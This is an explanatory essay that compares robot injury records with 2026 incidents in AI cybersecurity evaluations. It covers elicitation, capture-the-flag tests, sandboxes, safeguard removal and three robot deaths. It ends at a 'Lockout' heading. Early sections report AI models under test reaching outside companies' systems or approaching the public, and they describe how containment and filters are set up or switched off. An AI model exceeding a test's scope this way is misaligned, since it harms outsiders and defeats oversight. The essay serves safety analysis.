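# Why testers and evaluators face the greatest danger from untested systems

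## What testing involves and whom it exposes

Testing means trying out a machine or a piece of software before relying on it. At this stage people understand the system less well than they will later, and they often work on it with some of its restraints removed. Safety agencies have observed since the 1980s that many robot injuries happen while people program, set up, test or repair the machine, and several incidents in 2026 raised a similar concern about tests of AI models. These observations suggest that testers face more danger from a system than its later users do.

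*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's manual for inspectors, describes assembly, installation and testing as the stages at which workers first come near a robot and errors in its design first show. To teach a robot its movements, a programmer may have to stand within reach of the arm while the power is on and steer the arm with a hand-held control. Some of the safeguards that protect workers during automatic production may be inactive then.

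Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also test systems whose abilities they don't yet know. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the company tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Unlike a robot arm, which can hurt only someone close by, a model with a network connection can reach computers whose owners have never heard of the test.

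### Evaluation, red-teaming and elicitation

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on a model before release to learn what it can do and how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a model before or after deployment. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Developers also bring in third-party evaluators, which are outside companies or public institutes that build their own tests and give an independent view.

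Red-teaming is the search for ways to make a system fail or do harm, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. A red-teamer who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb first asks plainly, then tries disguising the request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. The paper also concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so a model that passes may still have harmful capabilities that the tests missed.

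Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model tools such as a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. A model that fails a hard programming problem with one try and no tools may solve it once it can run its own code and correct the errors. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

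The size of the effect makes any single score hard to interpret. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, the model's results kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about "a testing configuration". Evaluators who want a trustworthy upper estimate therefore have to give the model generous tools, time and freedom of action, which also enable it to do more damage if something goes wrong.

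### Capture-the-flag exercises and their boundaries

Much of the testing of hacking ability uses capture-the-flag exercises, which developers borrowed from the training of human security specialists. Evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, on a practice machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it, usually without specifying how. Each attempt by a model at a task is called a run, and evaluations involve many runs. AISI's July 2026 comparison of two practice networks, for example, took 122 runs with seven models.

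The scope of a test is the set of targets and actions that it permits. In that AISI comparison, the instructions named the simulated networks that the models were allowed to attack and listed several other systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI (2026), whose own model had taken part. A written scope restrains a model only if the model follows it. Evaluators therefore add a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting other systems, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files the model can open. AISI concluded in its *Incident Report* (2026) that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

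Sandboxes differ in what they shut out, and AISI's protected the institute much better than it protected everyone else. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines separated from its other systems, but deliberately gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

A released model usually comes with safeguards such as filters that screen for misuse, monitoring, and instructions about what to refuse. If a filter blocks a request during a test, the evaluators learn that the filter works but not whether the model could have carried out the request. Anthropic says it runs capability tests without the safeguards of its released models for this reason, "to measure what the underlying model can do". It has also described the practice as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and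 OpenAI lowers safeguards in some tests for the same purpose.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that attackers can get round a model's safeguards, so developers need to estimate the harm that someone with unrestricted access could cause. Developers also need to test the model with its safeguards on to find out whether they hold. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report only one of these two results.

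How hard evaluators should push a model depends on which attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that uses elicitation to "overcome model refusals" and to avoid underestimating its models. The reviewers gave that developer half marks because it had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. Such pressure encourages testers to remove restraints, though not always all of them. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, the models lacked the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too.

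Evaluators don't have to loosen the sandbox to test a model without its filters. Anthropic says such testing is safe only with proper containment. But removing the filters takes away one layer of protection, so safety depends more on the others. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability". A test that resembles a real attack is more informative but also harder to contain. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks evaluators to balance representative conditions against safety but does not specify where the balance lies.

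### Hazard, exposure and expected harm

ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as physical injury or damage to health (Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). For AI tests, harm must also include stolen data and damaged computer systems. Exposure is how long, or how often, a hazard can reach a person or an outside system. A safeguard is a measure that prevents harm, such as a fence around a robot or a filter on a model.

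These ideas combine in one relation:

expected harm = exposure × chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure × severity

Multiplying factors in this way goes back at least to William Fine of the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, whose *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards* (1971) gave a formula for ranking hazards and judging whether a remedy justified its cost. Kinney and Graham (1980) likewise multiplied three scores, including one for likelihood and one for exposure. Scores of this type rank hazards and are not probabilities. OSHAcademy's course *704 Hazard Analysis and Control* teaches the relation as R = E × P × S. OSHA describes a variant for robots in which assessors rate severity, exposure and the worker's ability to avoid the danger, then read the risk level from a table. In the relation above, avoidance is part of the middle factor, because a person who can see the arm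 coming and step aside has a lower chance of injury per hour.

An example with invented numbers shows why the factors need separating. Suppose a technician spends 20 hours a year inside a robot's fence, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury per hour, and an operator spends 2,000 hours a year outside it, with a 1 in 10 million chance per hour. The technician can expect 0.002 injuries a year and the operator 0.0002, so if the injuries are equally severe, the technician faces ten times the risk despite having a hundredth of the exposure. But if the factory employs one technician and fifty operators, the operators together can expect 0.01 injuries a year, five times the technician's figure. "The greatest danger" can therefore mean the highest risk to one person or the largest total harm, and the two may fall on different people.

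The relation also simplifies by treating every hour or run as equally dangerous, although the first hour with an untried machine is probably more dangerous than the hundredth, when testers have found and fixed some of the faults. And it gives the same value to a frequent small loss and a rare catastrophe, which most people would not consider equivalent.

Testing can both raise and lower exposure. It raises exposure because a robot programmer may need to work within reach of the arm, and an evaluator may give a model a route to the internet. It lowers exposure because testing is brief compared with years of use, and an unreleased model has few users. Testing can still involve many runs, however. Anthropic's review of its past cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access.

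The chance of a harmful event rises when behaviour is unknown and guards are off. OSHA notes that wiring and connection errors may stay hidden until the first test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators order the model to attack, and only the choice of target separates the exercise from a crime. Robot work has no counterpart to this. Testers do have training and equipment that ordinary users lack. A robot programmer, for example, holds an enabling device, a switch that allows movement only in its middle position, so the robot stops if a startled hand either lets go or clenches. But their skill does not fully protect them. OSHA describes over-familiarity as the most common human error, one that leads experienced workers to put themselves in a dangerous position. Other workers skip steps under pressure to restart production.

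Testers can often limit severity more directly than the other factors. OSHA's guidance limits a robot to 250 millimetres per second during teaching, slow enough for a person to get out of the way. Some checks, however, require a person to stand within the robot's range while it runs its program at full speed. Anthropic runs the evaluations it reviewed on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which limits the damage a misbehaving model could do to the company. Elicitation raises the potential severity because it aims to bring out the model's full ability.

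### Who may be hurt

The formula does not specify whose exposure counts, and at least three groups have a stake. Testers do the work itself, such as the technician inside the fence or the red-teamer who spends the day getting a model to produce violent or abusive material. The organisation running the test may lose equipment, data or money, or face legal claims, even if none of its staff is injured. With AI, this organisation may be a third-party evaluator rather than the model's developer, so a mistake by one can cause losses for the other.

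Outsiders are people who have no part in the test. Around a robot, they include cleaners and warehouse staff who pass through the fenced area, for whom OSHA recommends awareness training. Around an AI model, they can be anyone with a computer on the same network, including the internet. In the 2026 incidents, models under test at several organisations reached the systems of outside companies or approached members of the public, while AISI reported that no agent in its own case had attacked the institute's systems. Outsiders also have the least chance of avoiding harm. A technician knows that the robot has power and can keep a thumb on the switch, but a company whose server a model wrongly treats as a practice target does not know that a test is under way.

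The claim that testers and evaluators face the greatest danger from untested systems is therefore a hypothesis. If it is correct, robots should cause more injuries per hour of testing, setup and repair than per hour of normal production. Harm from AI models during tests should fall mainly on the evaluators and their organisations, and evidence that most victims are people outside those organisations would count against the hypothesis.

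## What injury records show about when robots hurt people

The usual evidence that robots are more dangerous during setup, testing and repair than during production is a statement that OSHA has published in various forms since 1987. In *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), OSHA told its inspectors that, according to recent studies in Sweden and Japan, "many robot accidents do not occur under normal operating conditions" but during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair. OSHA did not name the studies, and its reference list contains no Swedish or Japanese work.

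They are probably the two surveys that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) cited two years earlier. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes a death in Michigan and, in a note on non-fatal injuries, cites a survey that Sugimoto presented in Tokyo in 1977 and another that Carlsson published in Sweden in 1984. According to CDC, the largest proportion of injuries in both surveys occurred during programming or repair. That is accurate, but both surveys are small, and in the Swedish one the margin is a single accident.

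### The Japanese and Swedish surveys

Sugimoto reported 18 cases from Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety. Jones's 1986 doctoral thesis on industrial robots, *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, reproduces the table of causes. Six cases happened during programming, three while someone was moving the robot by manual control, and three through human error in installation, adjustment or repair. These three groups make up two-thirds of the cases. Only two cases fell under "stationary work", which Jones takes to mean normal operation. Two more involved unauthorised people in the work area, and two had other causes.

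Jones found these categories hard to interpret. Some describe how a machine moved and others describe a person's presence or mistake, yet a single accident can involve all of them. The survey also didn't report how many robots or users it covered, or over what period. Later papers describe the cases differently. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes them as accidents that caused injury, while *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) refers to 18 Japanese "near accidents", apparently the same cases.

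Carlsson had better material, a database kept by Sweden's National Board of Occupational Safety and Health. It listed 36 robot accidents between 1979 and 1983. Sanderson and colleagues report that 14 occurred during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup. Of the other seven, two involved people moving up against a robot and five were miscellaneous. Reclassifying one repair, programming or setup accident as normal operation would have reversed the order of the two largest groups.

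The near tie depends on what "normal operation" means. In Carlsson's own table, which Jones reproduces, the 14 accidents are labeled "adjustment in the course of operation". Carlsson explained that the most common cause of injury was a worker adjusting material by hand close to an arm with no screen or guard. OSHA's 1987 list puts adjustment outside normal operation. By that definition, 29 of the 36 Swedish accidents support OSHA's statement, but only 15 do if straightening a part while the robot runs counts as normal operation. In a review for a federal safety institute, Helander and Karwan concluded that the Swedish results only "partially support" the view that programming and maintenance are the most hazardous tasks.

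Exactly a third of the injured people were workers who dealt with interruptions to the machine or who instructed operators. The rest included robot operators and people working next to the robot. Even if most of the accidents happened during some kind of intervention, most of the victims were not specialists in testing or repair.

A third survey has the same classification problem. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of Labour asked 190 plants, with about 4,340 robots between them, about accidents in the previous four and a half years. The plants reported 11 accidents, including two deaths. The ministry classified eight of the 11 as "during operation", but its descriptions show that one of those eight happened while a robot was under repair, another while a worker was servicing a robot, and another while a worker was cleaning equipment within the arm's reach without cutting the power.

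OSHA evidently knew this survey, because seven of the ten example robot accidents in its directive closely match the ministry's descriptions, down to details such as the imperfect piece on a conveyor. The ministry had classed five of those seven as accidents during operation, but the directive lists them just below a statement that many accidents do not happen under normal operating conditions.

Bäckström and Harms-Ringdahl analysed 29 Swedish accidents from 1979 to 1981 and found that 60% occurred while an operator was correcting the robot or the part it was working on. Jones puts the comparable share in Sugimoto's survey at 17%, but gives the gap no weight because the researchers classified their cases differently. Jones was also fairly sure that Carlsson's 36 accidents include Bäckström and Harms-Ringdahl's 29, so the two Swedish studies can't be counted as independent evidence.

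OSHA's current manual still cites Sweden and Japan, but its list of dangerous activities now begins with "assembly, installation, and testing" and goes on to initial programming and maintenance. OSHA gives no source except a footnote crediting "RIA", the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body. NIOSH, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reports that it revised the chapter with OSHA and another trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation.

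The new wording makes the old studies sound more relevant to untested machines than they are. Neither Sugimoto's table nor Carlsson's has a category for testing. Sugimoto's table combines installation with adjustment and repair in a single category of three cases.

### Deaths in the United States, 1992 to 2017

The strongest evidence for the general pattern is much more recent and comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which uses data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. For this census, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states collect death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents on each fatal work injury, and they usually require two documents to confirm a case.

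The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched the written description of each death. His search terms included "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and "lifting arm" combined with certain machines. He read every match and kept only the deaths in which he could confirm that a robot was involved. On a second reading he noted the type of robot, whether it had hit the worker while moving under its own power, and whether anyone was doing planned or urgent maintenance on it at the time.

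He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot struck or otherwise touched the worker while moving under its own power. Manufacturing accounted for 32 of the deaths, and 29 occurred at employers with more than 100 workers. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the US car industry is, had six each. The total is small for a period in which robots became common. Carr (2023) cites it in a NIOSH presentation, *Robotics research in other industries*, under a heading about the good safety record of traditional robots.

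The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths, or 58.5%. Seventeen of the 24 specify the task, and in 12 of those the worker was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne treats the 58.5% as a lower bound, because a short description may leave out what the worker was doing. The census's standard codes assign only 11 deaths, or 27%, to being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning, partly because they have no equivalent category for workers who died in other ways.

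Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 (42.1%) and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017 (72.7%). This increase may partly reflect more informative descriptions, so it is weak evidence that robots became safer in production but not in repair. The descriptions identify the type of robot in 53% of the earlier cases and 91% of the later ones, and from 2011 the census allowed much more space for text. A maintenance task that went unmentioned in 1995 might well have been recorded in 2015. The numbers are also small, and by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

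Layne called the large share of maintenance deaths unsurprising and cited the Swedish and Japanese findings in OSHA's manual. His own count is independent of those findings. It covers a whole country for 26 years using one set of definitions, which none of the surveys from the 1970s and 1980s did.

### Why an earlier count gave 61 deaths

Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. This count is 20 higher than Layne's, even though it covers two fewer years and, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), uses the same census.

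Neither announcement explains the method, but the most likely reason for the difference is how strictly the researchers checked their matches. Layne rejected cases where the word "robot" appeared but no robot was involved in the accident, such as when the description mentioned robots only as part of the dead worker's regular duties. A count that kept such cases would be higher. There is also no agreed definition of "robot", and a broader one could raise the count too.

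Other records show how much a keyword search can overcount. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,399 possible cases from a deliberately wide search. Three reviewers read each case and kept 1,076, fewer than half.

Searches also miss cases. Layne thought his total was probably too low, because some descriptions lacked detail and others may have used terms he had not searched for, such as "manipulator". *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, attributes the difficulty of finding cases to the lack of standard codes for robot injuries and to records that do not describe in detail how an injury happened. The problem extends beyond the United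 States. *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, by Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues, cites earlier warnings that a high percentage of robot accidents may go unrecorded.

The disagreement over total deaths may not affect what the records show about when accidents happen. The extra 20 deaths would change the share that occurred during maintenance only if they really involved robots and the workers' activities differed from those in the other 41 deaths.

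### Injuries that workers survived

Deaths are a small and unusual part of the harm robots cause. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The researchers searched the written accounts for patterns in tasks, triggers and contributing factors, and recommended guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger. They also asked for more structured and detailed accounts.

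Suresh and colleagues point out that earlier work, including that study, did not examine robots' operating conditions in detail. They tried to do so using the 1,076 Ohio claims, the largest set of robot injuries so far. The state fund that supplied the data insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Most of the injuries were minor, and 85% of claims involved only medical costs or at most seven days off work.

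Two reviewers read each claim to determine whether the robot had power at the time. The robot had power in 522 claims (48.5%) and no power in 202 (18.8%), while the remaining 352 gave too little information. Power status does not separate repair from production, because a robot needs power for both production and programming. The researchers also did not sort the claims by whether the worker was operating or maintaining the machine.

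The workers' occupations are a rough guide to what they were doing when they were hurt. Welders and related trades filed 123 of the claims, and labourers who move materials filed 108. Industrial machinery mechanics, the people most likely to do repairs full time, filed 56, about 5%, and cleaners filed 22. These figures resemble Carlsson's finding that most of the injured were not maintenance specialists, although an operator may have been clearing a jam, and the occupation is unknown in about a fifth of the claims.

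Some claims did not involve a moving robot. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts or lifting robot equipment, accounts for 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips account for another 11%. Fatal accidents may therefore cluster in maintenance while ordinary injuries are spread across production work, but the Ohio data are too coarse to confirm this.

### Counts and rates

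All these figures are counts or shares of accidents. To learn which work is more dangerous, one also needs to know how much of it people do. If *a* is the number of accidents in non-routine work, *b* the number in normal operation and *s* the share of total exposure that comes from non-routine work, then

rate in non-routine work ÷ rate in normal operation = (*a* ÷ *b*) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

Suppose that repair, programming and setup made up 5% of the hours of exposure in the Swedish plants, an invented figure. With 15 accidents during this non-routine work and 14 during production, an hour of non-routine work would have been about 20 times as dangerous as an hour of production (15/14 × 0.95/0.05). Because the counts are so small, chance could easily have made this ratio half or twice as large.

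The answer depends heavily on the assumed share and on how Carlsson's 14 adjustment accidents are classified. In the last column of the table below, those 14 count as non-routine and all seven remaining accidents count as normal operation.

| Assumed share of exposure in non-routine work | Ratio if adjustments are normal operation (15 against 14) | Ratio if adjustments are non-routine (29 against 7) |
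|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 79 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 17 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 4.1 |

On the less favourable classification, the two rates would be equal if non-routine work made up 52% of exposure. For Layne's deaths the figure is 58.5%, even if every death without a mention of maintenance happened in normal operation. Few factories would keep robots that needed people to spend more than half their time on repairs. We can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is higher in non-routine work, but not about how much higher.

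Real exposure data are scarce, but Helander and Karwan collected some at one factory where robots welded frames for computer cabinets. One of them spent six working days there, observing and interviewing two robot operators. The operators cleaned the welding tip, close to the arm, about 30 times a day. They started the robot daily, replaced the welding wire twice a week, and adjusted the settings and reprogrammed weld points once a week. They programmed a new job only twice a year. Away from the arm, they loaded parts, inspected welds and lifted out finished frames, each about 15 times a day.

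In a five-day week, that is roughly 160 tasks close to the arm and 225 production tasks at a distance. If all the close tasks count as non-routine, their share is about 41%, and the Swedish ratio falls from 20 to about 1.5. Cleaning a tip probably takes less time than loading a frame, so counting hours instead of tasks would give a lower share and a higher ratio. This is only one factory, but it shows that 5% may be far too low where robots need constant attention. Tip cleaning made up well over 90% of the close work, so very little of that work involved anything new.

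The measured risk also depends on what counts as exposure. An operator who spends a shift outside a good fence is at work but hardly exposed to the arm. Per hour at work, repair looks dangerous largely because it brings people within reach. Counting only hours within reach would show whether the arm is more dangerous to someone repairing or programming it than to someone who reaches in during production, but the studies provide no basis for that comparison. An hour within reach might even be safer during programming than during production, because the arm is limited to a low speed.

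Some early researchers calculated accident rates per robot. A 1979 Swedish study, based on a questionnaire to 21 branches of the metalworkers' union, found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years. Helander and Karwan give this as one accident per 45 robot-years. That is slightly worse than the rate for industrial presses, until then the most hazardous industrial machines, which had one accident per 50 machine-years. Bäckström and Harms-Ringdahl later reported about one accident per 100 robots a year, which they considered a substantial underestimate. These rates are not broken down by task.

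The number of robots is uncertain. Jones notes that, at about the same time, Sugimoto put Japan's total at 150,000 and the British Robot Association put it at 65,000, probably because they counted different kinds of equipment. Carlsson described the 36 accidents but did not report how many robots of each type were in use or how many hours people spent on each task. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates for Ohio because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims there fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, but without rates, the effect of safer robots can't be separated from that of changes in the workforce.

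Researchers lack a record, for a known group of robots, of the hours people spend on each task, their distance from the arm, and the state of the power and guards. They would also need to record injuries in the same plants over the same period. Including near misses would make such a study quicker. Nicolaisen, whose work Jones describes, used a Swedish survey that recorded 24 critical situations at eight workplaces in 14 days. In 18 of them, the robot came close to a person or touched one.

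### Maintenance compared with testing

A larger problem for the claim about testers is that most of these accidents did not happen during tests. When a worker frees a jammed part from a robot that has run for years, the robot's makers and users have had time to find design errors, and colleagues may have cleared the same jam many times. The worker is in danger because the robot has power and may start moving, whereas the danger in a first test comes from faults that nobody has had a chance to find.

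The most detailed US evidence concerns robots in service. Layne could identify the task in 17 maintenance deaths, and 12 of these occurred during unjamming, sensor cleaning or troubleshooting, which are all typical of machines already in use. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues classified cases by how long the robot had been in service.

Programming is closer to testing, and it accounts for a third of Sugimoto's 18 cases. But programmers also work on old robots. At the welding factory that Helander and Karwan visited, operators corrected existing programs every week and wrote a new one twice a year. If other plants were similar, many programming accidents would have involved small changes to a familiar job.

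Engineers have other reasons to think first tests are dangerous. In a 1985 analysis that Jones summarises, Sugimoto and Kawaguchi considered how a robot could hurt someone at each stage of its life. They pointed out that people have to work close to a powered arm, that some robots cannot stand upright until workers have bolted them to the floor, and that programming step by step is tiring enough for attention to wander. These hazards are plausible, but the analysis doesn't include how often they caused injuries.

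Their account of stopped robots explains why repair and testing might be dangerous for the same reason. Robots stop for at least seven reasons. An operator may have pressed the emergency stop or the pause button, the controls may have detected a fault, or the program may be waiting for a signal from another machine. These stops can look alike to someone standing nearby, but in some of them the arm still has power, and correcting the fault sends the signal that restarts it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Moving parts of machines* describes the same danger in automated production generally, where people get in the way of unexpected movements while cleaning, adjusting, resetting or repairing machines.

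People also misjudge such pauses. In an experiment by Nagamachi, a robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused for up to four seconds, and volunteers rated how dangerous it would be to pick up the part. They rated pauses of three and four seconds as completely safe, however fast the arm had been moving. Nagamachi thought even these pauses would be unsafe in a real factory. Helander and Karwan, who describe the experiment, caution that the volunteers were students in a laboratory and might have been more careful at work.

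The records are therefore better evidence that proximity to a robot raises the risk of injury than that novelty does. People run a higher risk when they enter the reach of a powered robot whose next movement they cannot predict, and repair, unjamming and programming often require them to do so. Testing a new robot can put people in the same position, and an untried design adds uncertainty, so testers probably face at least some of the same danger. Layne accordingly recommends complete power shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on traditional industrial robots, without distinguishing new machines from old.

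The evidence on novelty itself is indirect. Suresh and colleagues cite international research in which injury rates rose during the first years after industries in developing countries introduced robots, and fell later as safety regulation took effect. This suggests that unfamiliarity is dangerous, but the research covers whole industries, so the people at risk would have included ordinary operators as well as the staff who installed and tested the machines.

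## Three robot deaths and the rules for working inside the guards

Injury counts show that robots mostly harm people who come within reach of a powered machine, but they don't show why those people were there or what could have stopped the robot. Investigators, police and reporters have described a few deaths in enough detail to answer at least part of those questions. One happened at a die-casting plant in Michigan in 1984, another in a water-bottling warehouse in Washington State in 2015, and a third at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea in 2023. Only the worker in South Korea was preparing a machine for a test.

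### A die-casting plant in Michigan, 1984

The man who died in Michigan was 34 and had operated die-casting machines for 15 years. Managers and coworkers considered him one of the best operators of the plant's two robots. He had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course about three weeks before the accident, according to Sanderson and colleagues, who visited the plant for NIOSH about a month after he died.

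His robot took castings out of the die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a trimming press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails and a gate stood around it. The gate had an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens. But a person could walk in without touching the gate, through a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine or a 19-inch (48 cm) gap between the rails and the press.

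At about one o'clock on a Saturday afternoon, the man went in while the robot was running automatically. Nobody saw him go in. He had an air hose, and colleagues thought he had gone in to blow scrap metal off the floor. The rear of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it was still driving toward the end of its programmed movement.

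The operator of the next machine could not see the spot and went to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Rescuers tried several times to move the robot with its hand-held control, but they freed the man only after fetching a control from another robot. He died five days later.

The robot had full power because it was in normal production, and it was guarded by rails with gaps instead of a continuous fence. The post, a safety measure meant to block the arm if it moved erratically, created a place where the robot could crush someone. According to Sanderson and colleagues, neither the victim nor the managers had recognised this danger. The company later replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

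Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's own behaviour may have been the main cause, since he had been warned not to enter, both in training and by colleagues. But colleagues had seen him inside before with the robot running, so people at the plant already knew that the rails did not keep workers out. His death was probably not the first of its kind in the United States, although the researchers call it the first publicly documented one. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an earlier accident, in January 1979, at a Ford factory in Michigan where robots picked parts from shelves.

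### A warehouse in Washington State, 2015

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator who had worked at a bottling company for about a year. When its sensors detected an obstacle, the laser-guided forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates fatal work accidents, explains that strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm.

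The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Someone then had to reset the forklift by hand before it could move again. If nobody pressed the stop, the forklift resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

Investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, and pulled the plastic away without pressing the emergency stop. The forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. Another worker, who had heard noises over the radio, found him slumped over the forklift and pressed the emergency stop when the forklift started to move again.

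The forklift had full power throughout. It had no fence because it shared the warehouse with people, and its sensors did not cover the space under the forks. The worker's protection depended on a warning sign and on his remembering to press a button. After the accident, the company bought long-handled cutting tools, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH: Robots that Work Alongside Humans Bring New Safety Hazards*. With these, workers can remove the plastic without going under the forks, which is more dependable than another reminder.

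### A packing plant in South Korea, 2023

The Korean victim worked for a company that installs robots. It had sent him to a plant in Goseong county to check one of two machines that lifted boxes of vegetables onto pallets, police said in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). He was testing the robot's sensor before a trial run planned for 8 November. The plant had already postponed the run by two days because of sensor trouble, according to the BBC's *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea*.

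Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports that the robot gripped him and crushed his face and chest at about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November. Security footage showed him moving near the robot with a box in his hands, and a police official thought the box had probably triggered it. If so, the sensor worked correctly and the man was standing in the way. Speaking to reporters, the official rejected the explanation in many headlines that the robot had mistaken a man for a box.

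Police initially thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. The robot clearly had power, but the news reports leave out whether it had a fence, whether anyone had bypassed a gate and whether the arm was moving at reduced speed. We therefore can't tell which barrier was missing. Even if human error was the cause, a slower arm or a working interlock might have made the same mistake harmless.

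The robot may not have been new. A plant official quoted by TechInformed said that the testing followed a change in workflow meant to make the robot more efficient. But an altered machine can be as unfamiliar as a new one. Of the three deaths, this one best supports the idea that untested systems endanger testers.

In both the warehouse and the packing plant, the victim seems to have given the machine the signal it was waiting for. OSHA describes a similar accident in which a service company's employee cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the arm struck him. Someone testing a sensor produces such signals on purpose, so the robot must be unable to act on them while anyone is within reach.

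### Fences and gates

The first protective measure is to keep people away from a robot that is running automatically. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish barriers that only warn people, such as ropes, rails and painted lines, from a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate, which makes it hard to enter without stopping the robot.

Later changes can make a good fence ineffective. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) describes a death at a fertiliser factory where someone had added an unguarded gate after the robot entered service. There was also a gap that people could squeeze through. A machine operator entered with the power on and accidentally triggered a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him against steel rollers.

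An interlock also gives little protection to someone who is inside with the gate shut. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of a February 2019 accident in which an American worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. Closing a gate should therefore not be enough to restart a robot unless another device can detect a person inside.

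The Michigan accident suggests that self-discipline is a poor substitute for a fence. Some safety specialists have worried that fences make people careless, and Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that some European countries were using fewer guards, partly to avoid a false sense of security. They cited no evidence that this reduced injuries.

### Lockout

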